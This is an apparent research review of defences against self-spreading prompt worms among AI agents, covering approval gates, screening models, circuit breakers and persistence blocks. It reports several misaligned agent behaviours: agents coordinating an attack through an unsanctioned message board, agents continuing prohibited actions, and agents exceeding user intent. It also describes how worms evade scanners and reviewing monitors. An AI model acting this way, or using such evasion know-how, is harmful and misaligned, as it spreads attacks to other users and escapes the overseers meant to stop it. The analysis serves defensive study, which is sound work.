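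Anthropic used this study to defend its own product decision, and the participants' task was different from reviewing messages. They had no code or colleagues of their own at risk, so someone about to send an email under their own name might read more carefully. But Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, whereas a worm's author would try to make the message look harmless, so people might catch a worm's messages even less often.

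Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly choose the mode themselves, and their choice may depend on the task, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reviewers than the experiment is.

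Many users skip approval requests, at least for some commands. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 62% had turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. A sizable minority let every command beginning with "python" run without asking, which allows an agent to run almost any program (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

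People might catch more bad messages if they had a clearer record of what the agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three user studies of how people check such records. A new design helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. That combination is risky for an approval gate, because a faster, more confident reviewer will let more messages through unless accuracy also improves.

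These results weaken the common assurance that users stay in control because the agent asks first. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticises OpenAI for holding users responsible because the agent asks for their approval. Microsoft similarly tells users of its consumer version of Cowork that they are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf, though it also warns them that hidden instructions may deceive Copilot. As with the virus throttle, checking messages for a worm mostly protects people other than the person who checks.

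### Why a worm's message can look like routine work

The AgentWorm attack travelled in the agent's ordinary replies, rather than in the strange messages to strangers that a reviewer may expect from an infected agent. A reviewer would see a useful answer to a real question, with a few extra lines. Zhang and colleagues worded the attacker's tasks in neutral, operational language so that they would blend in with ordinary work.

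Some of these messages contain very little for a reviewer to notice. On two of AgentWorm's three delivery routes, the agent sends only a link or a recommendation to install an add-on, and the harmful instructions are elsewhere. The add-on route was the most successful of the three, and its recommendation is among the least suspicious messages an agent could send.

In OpenAI's demonstration, most people would notice the unexpected reply in Spanish, but they might overlook the pasted copy of the infected email because email programs routinely quote the original message below a reply. The text might also be invisible to a person, as the hidden instructions in Måløy's Word documents were.

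People can even spread a worm themselves by sharing files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) used simulations to study personal assistants that could not contact one another. Each assistant had one user, and the users exchanged files such as reports and notes. An assistant that read an infected file stored the worm's instructions in its memory. When its user later asked for a new document, the assistant included the instructions in it, and the next assistant to read that document became infected.

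In the main version, the attacker also ran an outside service that inserted a fresh copy of the worm into documents sent by infected assistants, so the worm's text did not deteriorate as it spread. In larger simulations with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the worm reached 60–80% of assistants and travelled up to eight hops, even though a user had requested every reading and writing task.

The simulated users in the study followed a fixed list of tasks and never refused to pass on a file, so the study does not show how many real people would have noticed the added instructions. It does show that having a person at every hand-off is not enough if that person only passes the file on. To stop this worm, a user would have to read each document before sharing it, recognise the added instructions and remove them.

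### Asking less often

If people stop reading approval requests because they get too many, one remedy is to ask only about the messages most likely to do harm. Ou argues for this by analogy with the teams that monitor companies' networks for attacks. He cites machine-learning software that ranked security alerts, removing 54% of false alarms and cutting response times by 22.9% while keeping detection accuracy at 95.1%. However, an agent's user usually lacks those teams' training in looking for attacks.

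Claude Code's figures give limited support to asking for approval less often. Participants caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did after 50 requests. But a reviewer who always performed at the early level would still catch only about 17%, well short of the two thirds needed in the earlier example. Fewer requests might help more if each one covered a larger decision, such as whether an agent may contact a new organisation. The high rejection rate for plans is some evidence for this, although Anthropic did not test whether people notice dangerous plans.

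Asking about fewer messages also leaves more of them unchecked, and operators have to rely on other controls for those.

### Showing where an instruction came from

An approval request could also show what led the agent to write the message. A reviewer who read "this paragraph comes from an email sent by an unknown address" would have much better reason to refuse than one who saw only the draft. Cowork's previews and OpenClaw's command approvals show what the agent is about to do, but neither company lists the instruction's origin among the details shown.

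No experiment seems to have tested this on people reviewing an agent's messages, and the closest evidence is mixed. The record-checking studies suggest that more information about an agent's work may make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* found, in a test with 16 participants, that people who could intervene at each step of a spreadsheet task caught errors that a review at the end would have missed. Someone who has helped to write a message would probably also notice a paragraph they never asked for. But helping to write each message gives up most of the benefit of using an agent, and a small study of spreadsheet work is weak evidence for a rule about messages.

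Software also has difficulty tracing where an instruction came from. A program can compare an outgoing message with what the agent has recently read and highlight any text the worm has copied word for word, but this simple comparison may miss a worm that the model has reworded or stored in memory weeks earlier.

### Letting a second model screen first

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built a second model into the approval process. In Anthropic's version, a probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. A fast filter then checks whether each action the agent attempts looks dangerous, though many harmless actions, such as reading files, skip this check. If the filter flags an action, the second model checks it again with more reasoning before blocking or allowing it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the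 user has to approve actions again.

Adding the second step reduces interruptions but misses more dangers. Anthropic reports that the fast filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With the second step, the system blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of the real cases, or about nine of only 52. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

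OpenAI's version, called Auto-review, applies when Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can use. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, which left the user three requests to answer instead of 720. People might well read three requests carefully, but OpenAI has not published how accurately users judge them.

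In tests with artificial cases, Auto-review stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the tests included deletion and tampering, partly because the reviewer classified some of those actions as too minor to block. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees.

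The test that Anthropic commissioned, in which all 720 injection attempts on its newer models failed, also suggests how much protection screening adds. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when Codex ran with full access and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. With Anthropic's latest models, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded without screening, so there were almost none left for auto mode to block.

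None of these tests involved a message that copied itself, and auto mode's design could be a disadvantage against one. To keep hostile text away from the reviewing model, Anthropic shows it only the user's requests and the agent's actions, not the web pages, files and emails the agent has read. If a user asks Claude to answer an email and the draft contains a worm, the reviewing model sees a reply the user requested. It can't check whether the worm's text came from the original email. It also has to read the worm, because the worm is part of the message the agent is trying to send.

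Anthropic checks some messages between agents. When Claude hands part of a task to a second agent, a classifier checks the instructions first, because the second agent would see them as a request from the user. The classifier checks the second agent's actions again before the results come back, in case something the agent read has taken control of it. If this second check finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results, but with a warning attached. If those results carried a worm, stopping it would then depend on the first agent heeding the warning.

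Human reviewers vary, so a worm that gets past one may fail with the next. But if thousands of agents use the same screening model with similar settings, wording that gets past it once will probably get past it almost everywhere, and an attacker can look for such wording before releasing the worm. A model that stops 99% of a varied set of attacks could therefore stop nearly all of a given worm's messages or almost none of them.

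## The case for automatic halts when message traffic is abnormal

A circuit breaker halts messages when traffic is abnormal, without human approval. Unlike a screening model, it does not assess their content.

The main argument for an automatic halt is that people respond too slowly. The computer worm Slammer infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes. Automated systems can also do great damage quickly without an attacker. In August 2012, old code that had been reactivated on one server at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes when it had only 212 to fill. Wang and Saxena recount that the firm lost more than $460 million and that nothing outside the trading program stopped the orders.

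AI agents are slower than either, but still too fast for people to keep up with. Wang and Saxena measured just over four minutes per decision for TradingAgents, a published multi-agent trading system. At four minutes a hop, a worm that spread from each agent to three others would infect 6,561 agents at the eighth hop, 32 minutes after it started. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) says that real-time human oversight of agents will often be impossible, so safeguards must be in place beforehand. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* adds that an agent may carry on where a person or an ordinary program would stop. Matsuoka also expects fast spread over several hops to outpace manual response. These are judgements, though, and no experiment seems to have compared how fast a prompt worm spreads with how fast a team of operators responds.

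### What a delay costs

Suppose each infected agent causes g new infections an hour, after subtracting cleanups. The number of infected agents then grows in proportion to itself, which makes the growth exponential. If I₀ agents are infected at the start and the halt takes effect after a delay of T hours, the number infected at the halt is

I = I₀ × e^(gT)

In the terms used earlier, g = cp − 1/D. With the earlier example's four contacts a day, one-in-four chance of infection and three infectious days, g is 4 × 0.25 − 1/3 = 0.67 a day, and the number of infected agents doubles about once a day. Operators could probably deal with that worm by hand. If agents made four contacts an hour instead, g would be about one an hour, and a single infected agent would lead to these totals:

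| Delay before the halt | Infected agents at the halt |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 2.7 |
| 4 hours | 55 |
| 8 hours | About 3,000 |

These are averages, and they hold only while clean agents are plentiful. The delay includes the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the halt take effect, so it can easily reach eight hours if an alert waits overnight for an engineer.

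Since g and T appear only as a product, halving the growth rate has the same effect as halving the delay. Either would reduce the last figure in the table from about 3,000 to 55. A rate limit too loose to stop a worm can therefore still make a circuit breaker much more effective.

### How software engineers use circuit breakers

Programs often depend on services that run on other machines. If a service stops answering, the programs that call it can use up their resources waiting and fail as well. Michael Nygard popularised the circuit breaker as a way to prevent this, according to Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*. The breaker sits between a program and the service and has three states:

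- **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. This is the normal state, as current flows through a closed electrical circuit.
- **Open.** After too many failures, the breaker refuses all calls at once, without trying the service.
- **Half-open.** After a set interval, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the interval restarts.

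The breaker in Fowler's sample program opens after five consecutive failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts recent failures within a given period, and a breaker can also open at a set failure rate, such as 50%. Breakers often stay open only briefly, and one of Microsoft's software libraries waits five seconds by default before testing the service again. Fowler also describes a breaker that opens when a queue fills up, which is the same condition the virus throttle uses to block a machine. He recommends recording every change of state and letting staff open or close the breaker by hand.

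Three Dots Labs' *Circuit Breaker* explains that a rate limit applies all the time, whereas a breaker acts only after it detects a problem. The breaker can therefore leave normal traffic alone, but some of the worm's messages will go out before it trips.

### Adapting the breaker to agents

Two features of the standard circuit breaker must change for it to work against a prompt worm. It counts failed calls, but a worm's messages arrive successfully, so it has to count traffic instead. It also retests the service after a short time because many faults clear up by themselves, but a worm in an agent's startup file does not, and a trial message from an infected agent would go through without error.

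| Design choice | Ordinary software breaker | Breaker for agents' messages |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Failed calls | New recipients, messages sent or copies of similar text |
| Over what period | Often seconds | Minutes or hours, depending on how often agents write |
| When it trips | A number or rate of failures | Traffic well above that agent's or network's normal level |
| What it stops | Calls to one service | One agent, one channel or the whole network |
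| Who restarts it | The software, after a timer | A person, after someone has found and removed the worm |

The halt has to cover every way an agent can pass on text. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that OpenClaw agents could run, the attacker's tasks stopped completely, but the worm persisted and spread about as well as before because it used the agents' separate functions for writing files and replying to messages. A halt that blocked only commands would make the agents look harmless while they continued to infect others.

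Agents may also have routes that operators don't know about. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluation tool that runs each agent in a separate container, an isolated software environment. The containers shared a default network, over which a program in one could read data from another. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the transfer but still let it run programs locally. A breaker could use the same method to cut an agent off without stopping all of its work.

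#### One agent, one channel or the whole network

Halting a single agent disrupts the least work, but that agent will have messaged other agents before the halt triggers. If the limit allows five new recipients and each has a 40% chance of infection, every infected agent infects two more on average. With a reproduction number of 2, the outbreak grows even though every halt works as intended.

Halting a channel stops everyone in it from posting, which makes sense where a single post reaches many agents. A network-wide halt also stops infected agents that nobody has identified yet, but it stops all the clean ones too.

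*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes an intermediate halt that covers a failed agent and every agent that depends on it. In a simulated company with 17 agents, the failure of one agent blocked six others. The system labelled direct dependents differently from more distant ones so that staff would know where to look first. However, work in that simulation flowed only from higher tiers to lower ones. Where agents all write to each other, each may depend on every other, and the halt would spread to the whole network.

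#### Restarting safely

While an ordinary breaker is open, messages can pile up in a queue, and Three Dots Labs note that the system processes them once the breaker closes. After a worm outbreak, this would release every queued copy of the worm, so someone has to remove those copies before the breaker closes.

Operators should also avoid resuming an interrupted session where it stopped. Wu and colleagues gave agents records of tasks in which an agent had already begun doing something prohibited, and told them to continue. Across four model setups, the agents took prohibited actions in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. The records were synthetic and contained no self-copying text, but the result suggests that agents should restart from a clean state.

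Restarting all agents at once can cause another overload. *ContinuityBench* (2026) found such "retry storms" when many requests moved at the same time from a failed AI service to a backup with a limited quota. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a breaker for agents' tools that avoids this by returning traffic gradually, over several successful calls. Restarting message traffic gradually also gives operators a chance to notice an infected agent they missed.

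### An example from trip to restart

In this example, with invented numbers, a company has 60 agents that each write to one or two new recipients an hour. An agent's breaker trips when the agent tries to write to a sixth new recipient within ten minutes, and a third trip within 15 minutes halts all messages between agents. The worm makes each infected agent write to one new agent a minute and infects 40% of the agents that read it.

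| Time | Event | Breakers | Infected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Normal traffic | All closed | 0 |
| 10:02 | Agent A reads the worm in an outside email | All closed | 1 |
| 10:03 to 10:07 | A writes to five agents and infects B and C | All closed | 3 |
| 10:08 | A tries to write to a sixth | A's breaker opens and alerts an engineer | 3 |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | B and C write to five agents each and infect four more in total | A's open | 7 |
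| 10:16 | C's breaker trips, a minute after B's | Network halt | 7 |
| 10:16 to 13:00 | Engineers find the repeated text in the held messages, search every mailbox and startup file for it, and clean the agents | Network halt | 0 |
| 13:00 | Ten agents restart, with one new recipient allowed every ten minutes | Half-open | 0 |
| 14:00 | No copies have appeared, so 20 more agents restart | Half-open | 0 |
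| 15:00 | The remaining agents restart and the normal limits return | All closed | 0 |

Without the network halt, and with only the breakers on individual agents, the seven infections would have grown to about 14 within eight minutes and about 25 within another eight. Lowering the threshold to two new recipients would have cut the reproduction number to 0.8, but agents that normally write to one or two new recipients an hour would sometimes exceed it in normal work.

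The example also assumes that the engineers find every infected agent. That would be harder if the agents had reworded the worm, as they did in the AgentWorm tests. If the engineers missed one, the outbreak would start again after 13:00. The tight limits during the restart would slow it, and the engineers would have fewer active agents to search.

### Proposals for agent systems

Most circuit breakers for groups of agents exist only as proposals. The most detailed comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which considers large markets where agents trade services. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes breakers that respond to a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a surge in new tools. The response could range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity.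 Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that stopping an agent is not enough if it has already handed work to others. The system would also have to track every task the agent had started or delegated. Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents, which should make it harder for a worm to stay just below the threshold. But a worm's author could still find the threshold by experiment, or guess a low figure and stay under it.

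In December 2025, OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). A summary by the security company Aikido lists isolation boundaries, rate limits and circuit breakers as mitigations for "cascading failures", in which one agent's error spreads to others. The advice is general and gives no threshold or restart rule.

A breaker that monitors each agent separately may also miss an outbreak. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) proposes an automatic kill switch for unstable agents and compares the design with 11 known cases of agent failure, without running it. The paper rates the design's coverage as high for runaway resource use but low for the case involving collaboration between agents, because the design monitors each agent in isolation. In the 60-agent example, only the rule that combined several trips contained the worm.

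### A test in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena tested automatic halts on trading agents rather than on a worm. They first recorded how three language models traded in response to falling prices and a false report that a company was under investigation. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. Most of the agents sold within a few minutes of the false report, and the price crashed.

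Their halt, called the fast path, froze new orders for ten minutes when the price fell within a minute by more than three times its normal variation (standard deviation). It followed a fixed rule, without waiting for a language model to decide. They compared it with the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model.

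| Condition | After the false report | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no halt | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents, fast path | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |

The results support a fast path that halts trading without going through the model. When the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, the crash that began elsewhere deepened to 35.9%, but the fast path and a loss limit together held it to 9.2%. The fast path also halted trading in some calm hours. None of the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that bypasses the model. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a way to report failures.

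The type of response also mattered. When a rule made agents sell once they had lost 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 price shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limit. Stopping the agents instead avoided this. A message breaker could cause a similar chain reaction if it made every halted agent send a warning to its contacts, since the warnings might trip other breakers. Alerting the operators through a separate channel would be safer.

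### What stock-exchange halts show

Stock exchanges have far more experience of automatic halts than agent platforms do. A pause in trading is meant to give traders time to check whether a price fall reflects real news, and to let buyers return. US exchanges introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of May 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. EU rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders.

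In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the exchange keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. Trading did not pause in any of 300 runs with the false report, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

A message breaker that compares traffic with its recent average would have the same weakness. Suppose it trips when traffic reaches twice the average of the past hour. If a worm's traffic grows at the rate in the delay table, where g is one per hour, it is always about 1.6 times that average, so the breaker never trips. A fixed baseline, such as traffic at the same time last week, would avoid this problem.

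Halts can also encourage the selling they are supposed to stop. Traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, which economists call the magnet effect. Studies disagree about how common it is. In a well-known example, China introduced a rule in January 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a major share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days. On the second occasion, the index fell from 5% to 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, citing the magnet effect. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't show how much of the selling the rule caused.

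Ordinary agents have little reason to rush to send messages before a halt, since a delayed message rarely harms them as much as a delayed sale harms a trader. But a worm's author does have a reason, and could have the worm tell an infected agent to write to all its contacts in one message. The breaker therefore has to count recipients and hold any message that would cross the threshold.

A pause also helps a market more than it helps a network of agents. During a pause in trading, buyers can return and the price can recover, but infected agents are still infected when a pause ends. An exchange can stop all trading on its own market with one rule, but agents' messages travel through email, chat programs and shared files on systems that different companies run. If one system halts messages, a worm can still spread through the others.

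## The case that message controls cannot contain a worm

Rate limits, approval gates and circuit breakers all act on messages, but a prompt worm that has reached an agent's files can survive without sending any. Sceptics argue that slowing an infected agent's messages therefore leaves it just as infectious. A message control lowers the contact rate, but the infection lasts until someone finds and cleans the agent. Suppose a strict limit lets an infected agent reach one new agent a week, and each new agent has a one-in-four chance of being infected. The reproduction number is still above one if the infection lasts more than four weeks, and an unnoticed infection can easily last that long.

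Zhang and colleagues conclude that only controls that stop the worm from persisting can reliably contain it. A second objection is that agents also pass text to each other through documents and other routes that message limits do not cover.

### Tests of OpenClaw's built-in controls

Zhang and colleagues tested two optional security settings in OpenClaw. One restricts the agent to a few read-only shell commands or disables shell commands. The other, sandbox isolation, runs all of the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards file changes when the session ends. The researchers ran 180 trials with each setting, using four of their five models.

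| Stage of infection | Default settings | Shell commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the worm in its startup file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| The attacker's task runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent passes the worm on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Spread fell from 76% to 70% when commands were restricted, but the difference could be due to chance. The sandbox stopped the spread completely, because the altered startup file never reached the real disk and the next session began with a clean copy. This defence works whether or not the model recognises the attack.

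The result is strong evidence for blocking persistence, but Zhang and colleagues did not test message controls. They also checked for spread in a fresh channel, so a worm that forwards itself before the first session ends might still escape from a sandbox. Lee and Tiwari's worm spread through conversations without changing any startup file.

Few operators seem to enable command restrictions or the sandbox. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on the code-sharing site GitHub. These included 36 backups of configurations that people had run and 14 active deployments, and none of the 50 had enabled either setting. Of the 36 backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login does not stop a worm that arrives in a channel the agent already reads. People who publish their configuration files may be less careful than others, so the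 share of all operators who use a sandbox is probably above zero.

Operators can also tell the agent to be careful. The most specific warning Zhang and colleagues tested forbade agents to change their own files because of a message, a web page or an add-on's instructions. It reduced the success rate of the full attack from 65% to 37%. In many cases where this failed, the model read the warning and the worm in the same file, gave them equal weight and followed the worm because its steps were more concrete.

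### Infection through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives the clearest example of a worm that avoids message controls. The worm spread through users' shared files between assistants that could not message each other.

The researchers built 36 small simulated networks, half set in workplaces, such as customer support, and half in private life, such as planning social gatherings. In each network, 3 to 12 people had one OpenClaw assistant apiece, which they asked to read, write or edit files over 10 to 20 time steps. One file was infected at the start. The researchers ran every network twice with each of four models.

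| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Assistants that also stored the instructions for spreading it | Runs in which the goal reached a fourth assistant in a chain | Chance that reading an infected document passed on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% | 100% |

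Most of the attacker's goals were harmless, such as making the assistant record that its user prefers Coca-Cola. More dangerous goals, such as switching off a security check, spread less well. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs that reached a fourth assistant fell from 24% to 8%.

The researchers ran each model once on three larger networks of 30 assistants, for up to 60 time steps, starting each run with three infected files. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. These reproduction numbers show that documents alone can sustain an outbreak, but not that they would in a typical office, because the researchers designed the networks so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially infect everyone. Each model's figure is also based on only 19 to 30 early infections.

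Across the 12 runs, the most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% infected nobody. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each one's documents had the most readers in its run. Limiting how often assistants write would hardly have affected these three, because a document can keep gaining readers without any further action by its author.

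In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an assistant wrote an infected document at step 5. Over the next 41 steps, that document directly infected 14 others, which passed the worm on. It led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Halting the assistant at step 6 or resetting its memory would not have prevented any of the 14 direct infections, and after a reset the assistant could have caught the worm again from someone else's file.

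Documents also make it hard to tell when an outbreak is over. In another run, one branch caused no new infections for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants. An operator who lifted a halt after ten quiet steps would have acted too early. A file can also remain dangerous after an assistant reads it without catching the worm. One such file stayed in use and infected three other assistants, whose branches accounted for 25 of that run's 28 infections.

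All of these results depended on the attacker's outside service, which kept restoring the worm's text. The researchers tested a version without the service on one other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This version fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. Its main weakness was that infected assistants left the worm out of about a third of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about two thirds after that. The researchers spent little effort on improving this version, so a determined attacker might do better.

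### Channels that a limit does not cover

A rate limit covers only the channels where software counts messages, so a worm can spread through a shared folder, a web page or code comments instead. Agents may also create channels that nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned "message board" to coordinate a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack was not a prompt worm, but a cap on messages in approved channels would not have counted the agents' posts on that board.

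A company's limits can only restrict a worm that relies on its services. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that runs its own language model on the machines it takes over, so limits set by AI companies do not affect it. Theirs is a computer worm rather than a prompt worm. A prompt worm usually needs other people's agents and the services they use, so those services have a chance to restrict it.

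### Defences that block persistence

If a worm survives in files, the obvious alternative is to stop it from being written to them or read back. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studied worms in three open-source agent frameworks, which it keeps anonymous while the developers fix the flaws. The worm used files that the software reads on a schedule to check whether the agent has work to do. After the first message, it spread across three agents without any human action, including between agents on different frameworks.

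They then removed an agent's permissions one at a time:

| What the agent may do | Does the worm persist? | Does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

This table has evidence for both sides. Switching off messages stopped the worm from spreading but left the agent infected, as the sceptics would expect. Blocking file changes stopped the worm from persisting but not from spreading, so a defence that only protects files would also be incomplete. Zha and Wang give no success rates for these four conditions.

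Their proposed defence targets a sequence of three events. An agent writes text from an attacker to a file, the software later loads that file into the model's context, and the model then does something risky. Each part of the defence breaks the sequence at a different point:

- The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and rules. Only an administrator can, through a separate update.
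- The software labels any file that may contain outside text and refuses to load it back into the model while the model can still take risky actions. Ordinary programs may check the file, provided they return only something limited, such as an error code.
- The agent can suggest new memories, but the software accepts only entries that fit a fixed format and come from an allowed source. Free-form instructions for the future fail this check.
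- After the model reads anything from outside, the software blocks risky actions or holds them for approval. The restriction lasts until the software clears the model's context or an independent check finds it safe.

Zha and Wang prove that no attacker's text can complete the sequence if the software intercepts every relevant read and action and never loses track of a label. They report that the defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated on one of the frameworks. The proof assumes that the software denies risky actions after an outside read, but the design also lets a person approve them. The guarantee then depends on the reviewer's judgement, and reviewers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands.

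This defence against persistence includes a message control, because sending a message to another agent is one of the risky actions. An email assistant reads outside text whenever it opens an email, so its reply would then need approval or an independent check. Zha and Wang say normal work continued undisturbed, but they have not yet published measurements of the delay.

A less demanding option is to screen what the agent saves. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers asked a general-purpose classifier whether lists of assistants' memories showed signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 infected lists and none of 104 harmless ones. It also flagged all 24 lists containing legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. When the researchers asked instead whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, false alarms fell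 to four in 24. The classifier still caught reworded copies of the worm, but the tests did not include text an attacker had tuned to evade it.

This kind of tuning can work. Zhang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, a framework that scans add-ons for dangerous patterns before installing them. The scanner blocked all of their original add-ons but flagged none of the versions they rewrote to avoid its patterns. The rewritten attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw.

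### Extending the controls beyond messages

Supporters of contact controls can reply that software can also cap or hold uploads, shared files and changes to web pages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* itself suggests letting assistants connect only to approved outside addresses, or asking the user before an upload to a new destination, which would extend first-contact approval to files.

Such a gate would have had many chances to catch the main version of that worm, because at least 96% of infected assistants uploaded a document to the attacker's service. A user who had only asked for a summary might question an upload to an unfamiliar address. But in one log, the address looked like a compliance service on the company's own network, and a hurried user might well approve that. Blocking the upload would also not stop the weaker version of the worm, which needs no outside service.

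The document experiments also give some support to limiting contact. Most assistants that read an infected document caught the worm, but infected documents accounted for only 18% to 55% of clean assistants' reads, depending on the model. In the larger networks, infections grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, which the researchers attribute to how often people exchanged files. The amount of contact therefore limited the spread, though the relevant contact was a reader opening a document. The early reproduction number averaged 1.66 across all four models, so preventing a little over 40% of early infections would have brought it below one.

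Defenders could start with the most widely read documents, since the largest spreaders also had the most readers. This would help less with GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others.

Contact controls also do not depend on each owner's settings. A platform can limit every agent that posts on it, including those whose owners have never enabled a sandbox. That matters if most owners are like the 50 in the OpenClaw survey.

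The other part of the reply is that contact controls need not remove the worm themselves. They can keep the number of infections small while operators clean up, as long as the cleanup includes documents as well as agents. In the 36 smaller networks, 68% of the documents that infected assistants wrote carried the worm's instructions, and 55% carried them word for word. Searching for the worm's exact text would therefore find about four in five of the infected documents, and operators would need another method for the rest.

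## Does less contact stop an outbreak or only delay it?

Reducing contact stops an outbreak only if operators clean infected agents faster than those agents infect others. If cleanup is slower, the worm still reaches most of the network but takes longer. Zhang and colleagues accounted for both contact and cleanup when they projected how AgentWorm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Their formulas can also be used to calculate how strict a rate limit, an approval gate or a circuit breaker would have to be to stop an outbreak.

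### The projection and its threshold

In the projection, every agent is either clean or infected. In each cycle of interaction, an infected agent contacts k others and infects each clean one with probability p. Operators clean a share γ of the infected agents per cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. Zhang and colleagues turn these per-cycle figures into continuous rates:

growth rate = ln(1 + k × p)

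removal rate = −ln(1 − γ)

If growth is faster than removal, infections rise until new infections and cleanups balance. The share of agents infected then levels off at

infected share = 1 − removal rate / growth rate

If removal is faster, the worm dies out. The two rates are equal when (1 + k × p) × (1 − γ) = 1, which gives the threshold

k × p = γ / (1 − γ)

Suppose operators clean half of the infected agents in each cycle, so the right-hand side is 1. If 100 infected agents infect 100 others, cleanup cuts the 200 back to 100, and the outbreak stays the same size.

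Zhang and colleagues use five contacts per cycle, with 5% cleanup representing occasional manual checks and 50% representing very alert operators. The table applies their formulas to AgentWorm's average success rate of 63%, starting with one infected agent. The figures are new calculations, not results from their paper. The midpoint is when infections reach half their eventual level.

| Contacts per cycle | Eventual share infected, 5% cleanup | Cycles to the midpoint, 5% cleanup | Eventual share infected, 50% cleanup | Cycles to the midpoint, 50% cleanup |
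|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 8 | 51% | 14 |
| 2 | 94% | 14 | 15% | 71 |
| 1 | 90% | 24 | Dies out | – |
| 0.5 | 81% | 47 | Dies out | – |
| 0.1 | 16% | About 900 | Dies out | – |
| 0.08 | Dies out | – | Dies out | – |

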